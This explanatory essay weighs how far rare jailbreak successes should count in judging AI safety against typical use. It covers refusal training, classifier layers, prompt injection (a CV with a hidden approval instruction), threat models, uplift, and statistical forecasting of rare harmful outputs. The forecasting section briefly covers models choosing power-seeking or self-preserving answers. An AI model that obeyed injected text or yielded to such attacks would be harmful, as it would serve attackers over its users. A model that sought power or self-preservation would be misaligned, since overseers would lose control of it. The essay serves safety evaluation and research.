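# Jailbreaks and Typical Use: How Much Rare Adversarial Failures Should Count in Judging AI Safety

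## What are jailbreaks, and what do worst-case and typical-case safety mean?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The term applies mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers try to stop these models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and other harms. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests with separate software, monitoring how people use the system, or limiting who has access.

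Worst-case evaluation tests how badly a model can behave when someone is trying to make it misbehave, while typical-case evaluation tests how it behaves across the requests it receives in real use. The two can give very different results for the same model, and people who judge AI risk disagree about how much worst-case results should count when assessing what to expect from ordinary use.

### How a model comes to refuse, and why it sometimes does not

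Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and the model picks up whatever that writing contains, including dangerous knowledge. At this stage it has no tendency to refuse anything. A second round of training uses examples and feedback to teach it to answer most requests helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. The model still has the dangerous knowledge after it learns to refuse. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training text beforehand. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes this as one of five current practices.

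Companies add further layers of protection around the model. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company combines layers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers check each exchange as it happens, and staff later analyse usage for patterns of misuse. Anthropic also limits access, releasing the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Every layer misses some attacks, and companies hope that an attacker who gets past one will be caught by another. Classifiers also produce false positives, meaning that they block or flag harmless requests.

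Refusal training tends to fail on unusual inputs, and *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two reasons. First, developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful but also to be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Second, the model learns language from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand a strangely worded request and still fail to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers newer experimental support for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, blocking one phrasing leaves many similar ones that still work.

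Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These prompts often asked the model to play a character. Researchers then used other language models to automate the search for jailbreaks. By 2025 the literature was large enough that a post in ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog series, criticized researchers for competing over marginally higher success rates, though it acknowledged that nobody had solved worst-case robustness.

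The difficulty of jailbreaking varies by model and by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team had broken every model it had tried. One model took about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. These are hours of specialist work, and Davies said they are a rough measure. Still, they suggest that the effort a jailbreak takes and what it yields are better ways to compare models than whether a jailbreak exists.

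### Prompt injection is a different problem

People often confuse "jailbreak" with "prompt injection", a term the software developer Simon Willison coined in September 2022 for attacks on applications built on language models. These applications combine the developer's instructions with text from other sources, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

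The difference matters for judging ordinary use because the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, whereas an indirect injection arrives in a web page, email or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. The recruiter in the example did nothing unusual and still got a corrupted result. However, *SoK* (2026), a study of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works, so one attack can be both. In the usual case, according to Willison, a user may jailbreak a chat product by injecting a prompt that overrides the developer's instructions, which in many products contain some of the safety rules.

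### Three kinds of test input

Suppose a publisher trains a reading assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. In this example, revealing the ending stands in for causing harm. An evaluator could test the assistant with three kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Where it comes from | With the reading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | A sample of real traffic | A parent asks for a mystery set in Scotland that would suit a twelve-year-old |
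| Baseline prompt | A list of harmful requests, put plainly | A reader asks outright who the murderer is |
| Attacked prompt | A baseline prompt after the evaluator has applied a jailbreak | The reader asks the same thing inside a role-play |

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry and academic consortium, use the lower two rows. They gave eight models 264 plainly harmful prompts, then gave them jailbroken versions of the same prompts. The drop in safe answers between the two rounds, which they call the resilience gap, measures the effect of the jailbreak alone, because the harmful aim stays fixed and only the wording changes. They stress that a strong baseline score does not show that a system will stay safe under attack.

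It does not establish that the system is safe in typical use either, although readers often assume it does, and the terms encourage this. "Baseline" sounds like normal conditions, and Maple and colleagues also call these prompts "unmodified" and "naïve". But a baseline prompt is a request for something harmful, and most people never send one. The benchmark's designers took 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards, so requests about indiscriminate weapons count as much as requests about defamation, and human reviewers checked that each prompt was suitable for turning into an attack. This is a sensible way to build a jailbreak test, but it does not produce a representative sample of everyday use.

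The reading assistant shows how the two can differ. It might refuse every blunt question about the murderer but give away the ending when a parent asks for a short description of the plot. It might recommend a gruesome book to a child, which a test about endings would never detect. It might also refuse to discuss novels at all, and get a perfect baseline score while being useless. Maple and colleagues similarly observe that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". The safety benchmark from which their baseline derives evaluates one prompt and one answer at a time, so by design it leaves out some harms that build up over many conversations.

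A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *p(x)* be the share of real traffic that consists of request *x*, and *f(x)* the chance that the system answers *x* harmfully. Then:

- The typical-case failure rate is the sum of *p(x)* × *f(x)* over all the requests people send.
- The baseline failure rate is the plain average of *f(x)* over the evaluator's list, with *p(x)* playing no part.
- The worst case is the highest *f(x)* among all the inputs that a given attacker could find.

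Suppose one request in 10,000 asks the assistant outright for an ending, and the assistant reveals it in a tenth of those cases. That makes one revealed ending per 100,000 requests. If the assistant also lets an ending slip in one of every 1,000 ordinary answers, that adds about a hundred more. Reducing the failure rate on outright requests to zero would then remove about one per cent of the revealed endings.

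The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction because it counts every failure equally. Maple and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harmful outcome is and how severe its consequences are. Adding a severity term *s(x)* inside the sum would account for both, and a request that almost nobody sends could then dominate the total if it led to severe enough harm. Real traffic also contains some baseline prompts and some jailbreaks, so a faithful sample would include a few of each, but probably too few to say much about them. This is one reason evaluators test them separately.

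### How much a jailbreak unlocks, for whom, and compared with what

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. In the running example, a trick that works on only one novel is narrow, and one that extracts the ending of any book in the catalogue is universal. Davies uses a stricter idea, a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information through all the exchanges a harmful project would need, and contrasts it with getting a model to say something toxic once. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though the company thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

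People can disagree about whether something counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports that a hacker announced one shortly after the model's launch and the company denied that it was real. Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. A user who gets one of those requests through has bypassed a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous, which the company calls a minor jailbreak. Deciding whether a given finding belongs in that category takes judgement, and the developer making the decision has an interest in the outcome.

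Any claim that a model "withstands" jailbreaks also needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, access and budget they have. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can send one message and read the reply, but can't see the system's inner workings. Their results therefore don't cover attackers who coax a model over a long conversation, or who download a model and alter it directly, though all eight models they tested were available for download. Davies reported much less progress in protecting models against that kind of access, since the attacker can remove the safeguards.

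Uplift is what a model lets a person do beyond what other available tools already allow. It is the first test in Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, and a jailbreak with no uplift gets the lowest rating without further scoring. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else could would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but finding the same flaw today would give none, because every scanner detects it. Similarly, the reading assistant's secrets provide very little uplift if the endings are already in an encyclopedia. Uplift can also vary between people, since material that doesn't help an expert may be a real help to a novice.

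### The dispute

One side of the argument holds that rare attacks misrepresent a product that is safe for nearly everyone who uses it. Anthropic took this position in June 2026, when a US government order over a reported jailbreak led it to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow potential jailbreak should not force the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning does not depend on it. If every model has some jailbreak, finding one is weak evidence about what the usual customer will experience. The other side replies that a model is not safe if its safeguards fail under attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak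 Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that developers' safeguards "are not robust" because researchers consistently find ways around them, even if companies can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they know of it. On this view, a safeguard against misuse exists to stop people who intend misuse, so its record with everyone else is weak evidence that it works. Both sides can accept the same test results but disagree about how likely someone is to use a jailbreak to do serious harm, and about whether harm to people who never used the model should count in judging its ordinary use.

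## Why do some researchers say jailbreaks reveal little about ordinary use?

Sceptics give several reasons for doubting that a successful jailbreak is good evidence about how risky a product is in ordinary use, and some of these reasons are stronger than others.

### Safety depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it is safe. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as a colleague's email might. The harmful part is the file, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the only way to make sure that a model never writes a phishing email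 is to make it refuse to write emails.

They see the same problem in biology, because most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation could likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

None of these people needs a jailbreak. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that jailbreaks might be fixable, but that fixing them would not prevent this kind of misuse. If they are right, a model could resist every known jailbreak and still be useful to a fraudster. Conversely, a model that fails every jailbreak test can be harmless in a particular product. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The user sees one of those two answers no matter what someone makes the underlying model do.

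Safety engineers for aircraft, cars and medical devices already think this way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it touches frail people, and in a factory, where maintenance staff are most at risk. They also say a component is hard to assess before anyone knows its use. An electric car might have one motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

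Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they go further and argue that refusal training is inherently brittle because a model usually lacks the context needed to judge a request. Supplying that context, for instance by giving the model extensive access to a user's personal information, would create new security risks. They acknowledge, though, that training models to behave well has reduced harmful outputs and can slow casual attackers.

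Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with many of their points but objected to the sweeping conclusion. He argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. Choosing the best level takes care, and he thought blanket statements ruling out either one did not help.

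Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support him. They accept that some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, because that burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

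This suggests that the disagreement is mostly about the tradeoffs of refusal, which depend on how well a model can recognize harm from the request alone and how much legitimate use a refusal would block. Phishing emails are hard to recognize from the request, and refusing to write them would block too much legitimate use. Refusal works much better for detailed instructions for building a weapon, which few people need and which look dangerous in almost any setting. A jailbreak that extracts such instructions has defeated a useful safeguard, and the context argument gives little reason to ignore it.

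Context also matters less when many products run on the same model. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) mostly side with the sceptics and want researchers to test whole products in realistic settings. Yet they note that a universal jailbreak can leave many products vulnerable at once. Engineers use the term "common mode failure" when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. McDermid and colleagues suggest that this idea could help in judging how strong AI safeguards are. Testing the model by itself is a reasonable way to look for such weaknesses. For a general chatbot, the model and the product may also differ little.

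### Unrealistic attackers

In *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, Ivan Evtimov accepted that adversarial testing is useful but objected to the attackers that researchers imagine. Much of the field's approach comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where researchers used algorithms to find tiny changes to a picture that would make the system misidentify it. People can attack a language model much more easily, by writing to it. Evtimov said that studying worst-case attackers with advanced search methods "has its place" but had taken over too much of the literature, and that researchers had not considered carefully whether the resulting jailbreaks were relevant to real safety problems.

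Wang and colleagues at the company Scale AI give examples of assumptions that a realistic threat model would rule out. Some studies assume an attacker who can send a hosted chatbot unlimited requests without hiding their purpose, although the chatbot's provider could ban that user or fix the weakness. Other studies assume an attacker who has a full copy of the model but attacks it only with prompts, although that attacker could usually remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. Tim Van hamme similarly argues in *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security company Blue41, that attackers choose the easiest method. They can download a capable model from which someone else has already removed the safeguards, so they have little reason to keep trying to jailbreak a well-defended one.

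These are good reasons to distrust a particular test, but they do not show that jailbreak tests in general exaggerate the danger. One of Evtimov's main complaints is that researchers have mostly ignored attacks spread over a long conversation, although he considers such attackers very common. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks, the only kind in the MLCommons benchmark, remain highly vulnerable over several messages. A more realistic test could therefore find more failures than current ones do.

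Being able to ban users supports the sceptics' argument only for certain harms. Wang and colleagues argue that if a few people send many of the harmful requests, a company can prevent much of the harm by finding and removing those users, even when some of their jailbreaks work. This is a sensible approach to a scam that takes hundreds of messages. It is much less reassuring if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, because the company may notice the user only after the answer has gone out. Wang and colleagues limit their claim accordingly.

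### Higher scores without new understanding

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the ICLR post about competition over success rates, Javier Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which research groups competed for years to get better scores. He suggests that before starting a project, researchers ask whether they are likely to discover a new way in which safeguards fail or only a better version of a known attack. Because role-play is already known to be able to work, he sees little value in another fictional scenario, or in papers showing that a small change to an old attack gets past the latest patch. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern as a cat-and-mouse game like those between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

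If Rando is right, the number of published jailbreaks is a poor guide to risk. Fifty papers may mostly describe the same weakness, even if they look like growing evidence that a model is dangerous. A reader would then learn almost nothing about ordinary use from the fiftieth.

Rando still considers worst-case robustness an unsolved problem. He agrees that systems have become more robust in practice, but credits this mostly to the layers that companies build around closed models. He adds that companies' growing secrecy about these systems makes it harder for outsiders to judge what has improved.

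Later testing at the UK AI Security Institute fits this account. Davies found that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the gains in safety to investment in engineering. That is encouraging for companies willing to pay for safeguards, but it also means we should not expect more capable models to become safe by themselves.

Some of Rando's colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought most of that effort would do more good elsewhere. This debate is about how researchers should spend their time and has little bearing on how dangerous a working jailbreak is, so Rando's post supports the wider sceptical case less than its title might suggest.

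### Whether the answer was available anyway

The uplift argument is more directly about harm. Van hamme argues that jailbreaking the models he discusses gives people little they could not find through search engines or textbooks, so getting past the safeguards has a "relatively modest" real-world effect.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a more careful method for making this judgement. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, rather than about jailbreaks. The reasoning carries over because both can give people a model's abilities without its safeguards. The authors ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology or with other models. Their method has six steps, which they apply to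 two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or groups target public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping software already make this possible |
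| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no successful malicious use of open models | Open models make it easier for non-experts, and real cases have caused clear harm |
| Ease of new defences | AI can also help defenders | Difficult, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
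| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance does not change dramatically as models improve | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for the images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They wrote that none of these six studies was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but that this did not mean the studies were wrong.

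This does not show that the risk is absent. The authors cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet alone in getting the information needed for a biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize one of these, by OpenAI, for measuring only the search for information. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and equipment. The study did not test whether AI could help someone acquire them, so its finding does not rule out an advantage there.

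The image example also shows that a model can increase harm even when people could already do the same thing without it. Photo editing software has existed for decades, but it takes skill. Open models let far more people make these images, including images of a specific person. A chatbot could likewise let more people use information that is technically public but scattered across textbooks few people understand. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer can differ by subject.

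Estimates of uplift also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker, and was explicitly based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would hold. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" in cybersecurity, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. They still favour strengthening those systems over restricting models, partly because they think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, jailbreaking a leading model gives attackers a head start of a few months, which could be enough to do serious damage but also gives defenders time to prepare.

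Van hamme, too, calls the current situation temporary. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by 2026 leading developers and government AI institutes were treating a major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI as a credible concern. Their concern does not show that jailbreaks have already helped with such an attack, but it makes it hard to assume that uplift is negligible.

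The marginal risk of a jailbroken model also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose ten companies release equally capable chatbots, all easy to jailbreak. Each company can truthfully say that its chatbot adds almost no risk, because an attacker could use one of the other nine. But the ten together may add a great deal of risk compared with a world before any of them existed. The framework allows either comparison, so anyone who reports a low marginal risk needs to say which one they made.

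Finally, a jailbreak that produces nothing harmful can still be informative. A tester might use a new technique to extract a recipe that is in every library, which gives nobody any uplift. If the technique also works on requests for information that is not in any library, the harmless result was an early warning. This is a greater concern with universal jailbreaks than with narrow ones.

### Three meanings of "safe when used responsibly"

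One could summarise the sceptical case as "most models are safe when used responsibly", though none of the researchers above puts it quite that way. That sentence can mean three different things.

The claim that a model is safe when used responsibly may mean that almost no one who uses it sensibly causes or suffers serious harm. Anthropic's argument against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak depends partly on something like this. It may well be true, but jailbreak research cannot establish it, even if that research finds nothing alarming. Sensible people can also get bad answers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects in which most models often answered questions about the election incorrectly. Typical-case evaluation is needed to find out how common such failures are. The claim also becomes empty if "responsibly"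 just means "without anything going wrong", because then no amount of harm could count against it.

The slogan may instead mean that the person who misuses a model is to blame, not the company that made it. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this view in their 2026 essay, where they object that restricting releases places the burden on companies instead of on the malicious people who cause the harm. But in 2024 they wrote that developers profit from the beneficial uses of AI and so should, morally, bear some of the costs of the harmful ones. The law may divide responsibility differently. Deciding who is to blame does not show how likely the harm is, so there is still good reason to test a model's safeguards even if the person who misuses it is fully to blame.

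The sceptics give little support to the third possible meaning, that evaluators should measure responsible use and largely ignore jailbreaks. Evtimov wants tests with more realistic attackers, and Wang and colleagues want some testers to act as ordinary office workers while others act as intruders. Narayanan and Kapoor would also keep adversarial testing, but mainly as early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, since developers have more reason to avoid bad news.

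The empirical claim can be true even when this claim about measurement is false. Suppose two chatbots each handle ten million conversations a day, and in one conversation per million, someone uses a jailbreak to seek help with serious violence. The jailbreaks work 1% of the time on the first chatbot and 90% of the time on the second, but both treat everyone else equally well. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of containing any of these attempts, so an evaluator who looked only at ordinary traffic would almost certainly rate the chatbots the same. Over a year, though, each chatbot would face about 3,650 attempts, of which about 37 would succeed on the first and about 3,285 on the second.

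Nearly everyone uses both chatbots responsibly and safely, but only a test that deliberately looks for the failure would tell them apart. How much the difference matters depends on what those 3,285 people received. If all of it was available in the local library, the second chatbot may be hardly more dangerous than the first. Otherwise, the failures could outweigh everything else the evaluator measured. Wang and colleagues write that one set of bioweapon instructions may be more serious than a hundred minor violations.

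## Why might a rare failure matter to everyone?

If each request to a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, someone who makes 1,000 requests a year has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a failure that year and could reasonably ignore the risk. A developer who serves hundreds of millions of people can't ignore it, and neither can a bystander if the failure helps someone hurt other people. The case for taking rare failures seriously depends on how attackers find them, how many requests a popular model answers, and, more controversially, what a failure reveals about the model's training.

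### Attackers choose what they ask

The typical-case failure rate weights each request *x* by *p(x)*, its share of real traffic. That share reflects how often people sent the request before anyone knew what it could do. Suppose one odd wording makes the reading assistant give away any ending, and readers stumble on it once in 50 million sessions. One of them posts it on a forum, and 20,000 people use it the following week. This raises *p(x)* but doesn't change the assistant or *f(x)*, its chance of failing on that wording. Nobody could have predicted the increase from a sample of earlier traffic.

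*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability relative to a probability distribution over the tasks users will give it in practice. A low failure rate therefore describes how a model performs with a particular population of users, and it may not hold when people with other aims start using the model.

An attacker can send the same request many times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. A provider may notice 300 attempts, but someone running a downloaded model doesn't face that check.

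This argument gives some discovered failures more weight than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can turn up failures too rare to arise in practice. If a specialist team needs weeks and full access to a model's internals to find one bad input, that is weak evidence of what a casual user will find. Publishing a jailbreak also alerts the developer, who may be able to block it. The argument applies most strongly to failures that somebody has the motive and means to find, and that can spread or do serious damage before the developer responds.

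### How small chances add up

Let *p*, without the *x*, be the chance that a single request ends in failure, and suppose that *n* requests are independent. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at ten million requests a day, the chance of at least one failure in a day is about 99.995%, and the expected number is ten. With only one million requests, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, because some days would have two or three failures and others none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to argue that rare failures are inevitable at the scale of deployment, since people query language models billions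 of times a day.

The same formula shows how little a clean test record can prove. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, that result would occur only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 300,000 failures in 100 million sessions. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't establish that. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about three million clean tests.

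Measuring a small rate takes even more work than ruling it out. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that an evaluator would need about ten million samples to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10%. The effort can be worthwhile because models that look equally good on an ordinary test may fail at different rates. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, the estimated failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4.

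Developers with plenty of real traffic face the same limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. Graders then count the bad replies. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, accurate enough to be useful for common problems. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it still uses adversarial testing for rare failures.

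### When failures come in clusters

This arithmetic assumes that requests are independent, which isn't true when people copy each other. It still holds if some requests are much riskier than others, as long as each one is drawn independently from the same traffic.

Suppose one distinct request in a million always fails and the rest never do. If ten million people each write their own request, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.995%. If they instead copy their requests from 10,000 popular posts, with 1,000 people using each post, there are only 10,000 distinct requests, and the chance of any failure falls to about 1%. But a bad request would then fail 1,000 times. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but copying produces long periods without failures and occasional bursts. A developer who sees no failures for months may have a safe model, or may not have had a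 burst yet.

Clustering can also make a test look larger than it is. An evaluator could send 1,000 different requests 3,000 times each and report three million clean tests. That would be good evidence that the model handles those 1,000 requests safely. But the sample size is still 1,000 for estimating what share of other requests are dangerous, and by the rule of three, that share could be as high as 0.3%.

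There is good evidence that risk is concentrated in particular requests. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful questions from a standard benchmark and had another model reword each one 25 times, without trying to create a jailbreak. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording and about a one-in-five chance with the riskiest rewording, so a test that used only the original would have missed almost all of the danger.

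### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for evaluators. Sampling ordinary requests shows how often common failures happen but rarely catches the worst ones. Evaluators can find those by searching for bad inputs, but the search doesn't show how often they would occur. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get around this by forecasting rare failures from a small sample.

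They start by giving each request a probability instead of a pass or a fail. A request that the model has refused a hundred times may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and they call this chance its elicitation probability. Two requests that both "passed" can then look very different, if one would fail once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. The method has four further steps:

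1. Take a sample of requests from the same source as the ones expected after release, and estimate the elicitation probability *q* of each.
2. Convert each *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), which rises as the request becomes riskier.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like rare floods, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points will lie close to a straight line.
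4. Extend the line to the deployment's size. For 100,000 requests, read off the score that only one request in 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

An invented example shows what the straight line implies. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 requests and finds that the riskiest 1% have at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance of failing, while the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1% (10⁻²) chance. Moving to requests ten times rarer cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that each further factor of ten also cuts the exponent by a third.

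| How rare the request is | Its chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Even if an ordinary test of these 1,000 requests produced no harmful answers, the evaluator can now predict that a deployment of 100,000 requests will probably include one that fails about an eighth of the time. The same curve also gives the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment. Because each request has its own probability of failure, *qᵢ*, the simple formula becomes one minus the product of all the (1 − *qᵢ*) terms. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single request is likely to fail.

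To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest, was less accurate and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can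 penalise underestimates more heavily for this reason.

A factor of ten is a large error, and some errors were much larger. Across all the settings, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale). Most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence because that is quick to compute, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. When the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, though they could only run a smaller experiment this way.

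The researchers also tested the method on requests with no attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and forecast how likely the riskiest of these was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of about 15%. Choosing such an answer is very different from taking the action, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result suggests that forecasting can also help with rare failures that don't involve misuse.

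The forecasts' largest weakness for judging a real product is that they assume future requests will resemble the tested ones, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will send different ones. No one checked the forecasts at the scale of billions of requests, because doing so would cost too much. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue to that scale, but this is a guess based on much shorter extrapolations.

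### Later attempts to measure rare failures

Later work has mostly tried to make the first step faster, since estimating a tiny probability by repeatedly asking the same question takes a very long time. Angell and colleagues found that some harmful requests got a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. They use importance sampling, a standard technique that makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal activity so that it answers harmfully more often, then sample answers from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the alteration made more likely counts for less.

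Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original one time in 10,000. In 500 samples, the altered model would produce about 50 harmful answers, each counted as roughly a thousandth of an answer. Their sum divided by 500 is one in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled the original model 500 times would most likely see no harmful answers. In tests on five open models, Angell and colleagues matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used 30% of their reworded questions to accurately forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, though this is a much smaller extrapolation than from 900 requests to 90,000.

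Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by retraining a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. They estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in one set of tests, their method took on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling. However, many of these events were simple, such as whether a particular word fragment appeared, because the researchers needed to check their estimates against the true probability. The larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

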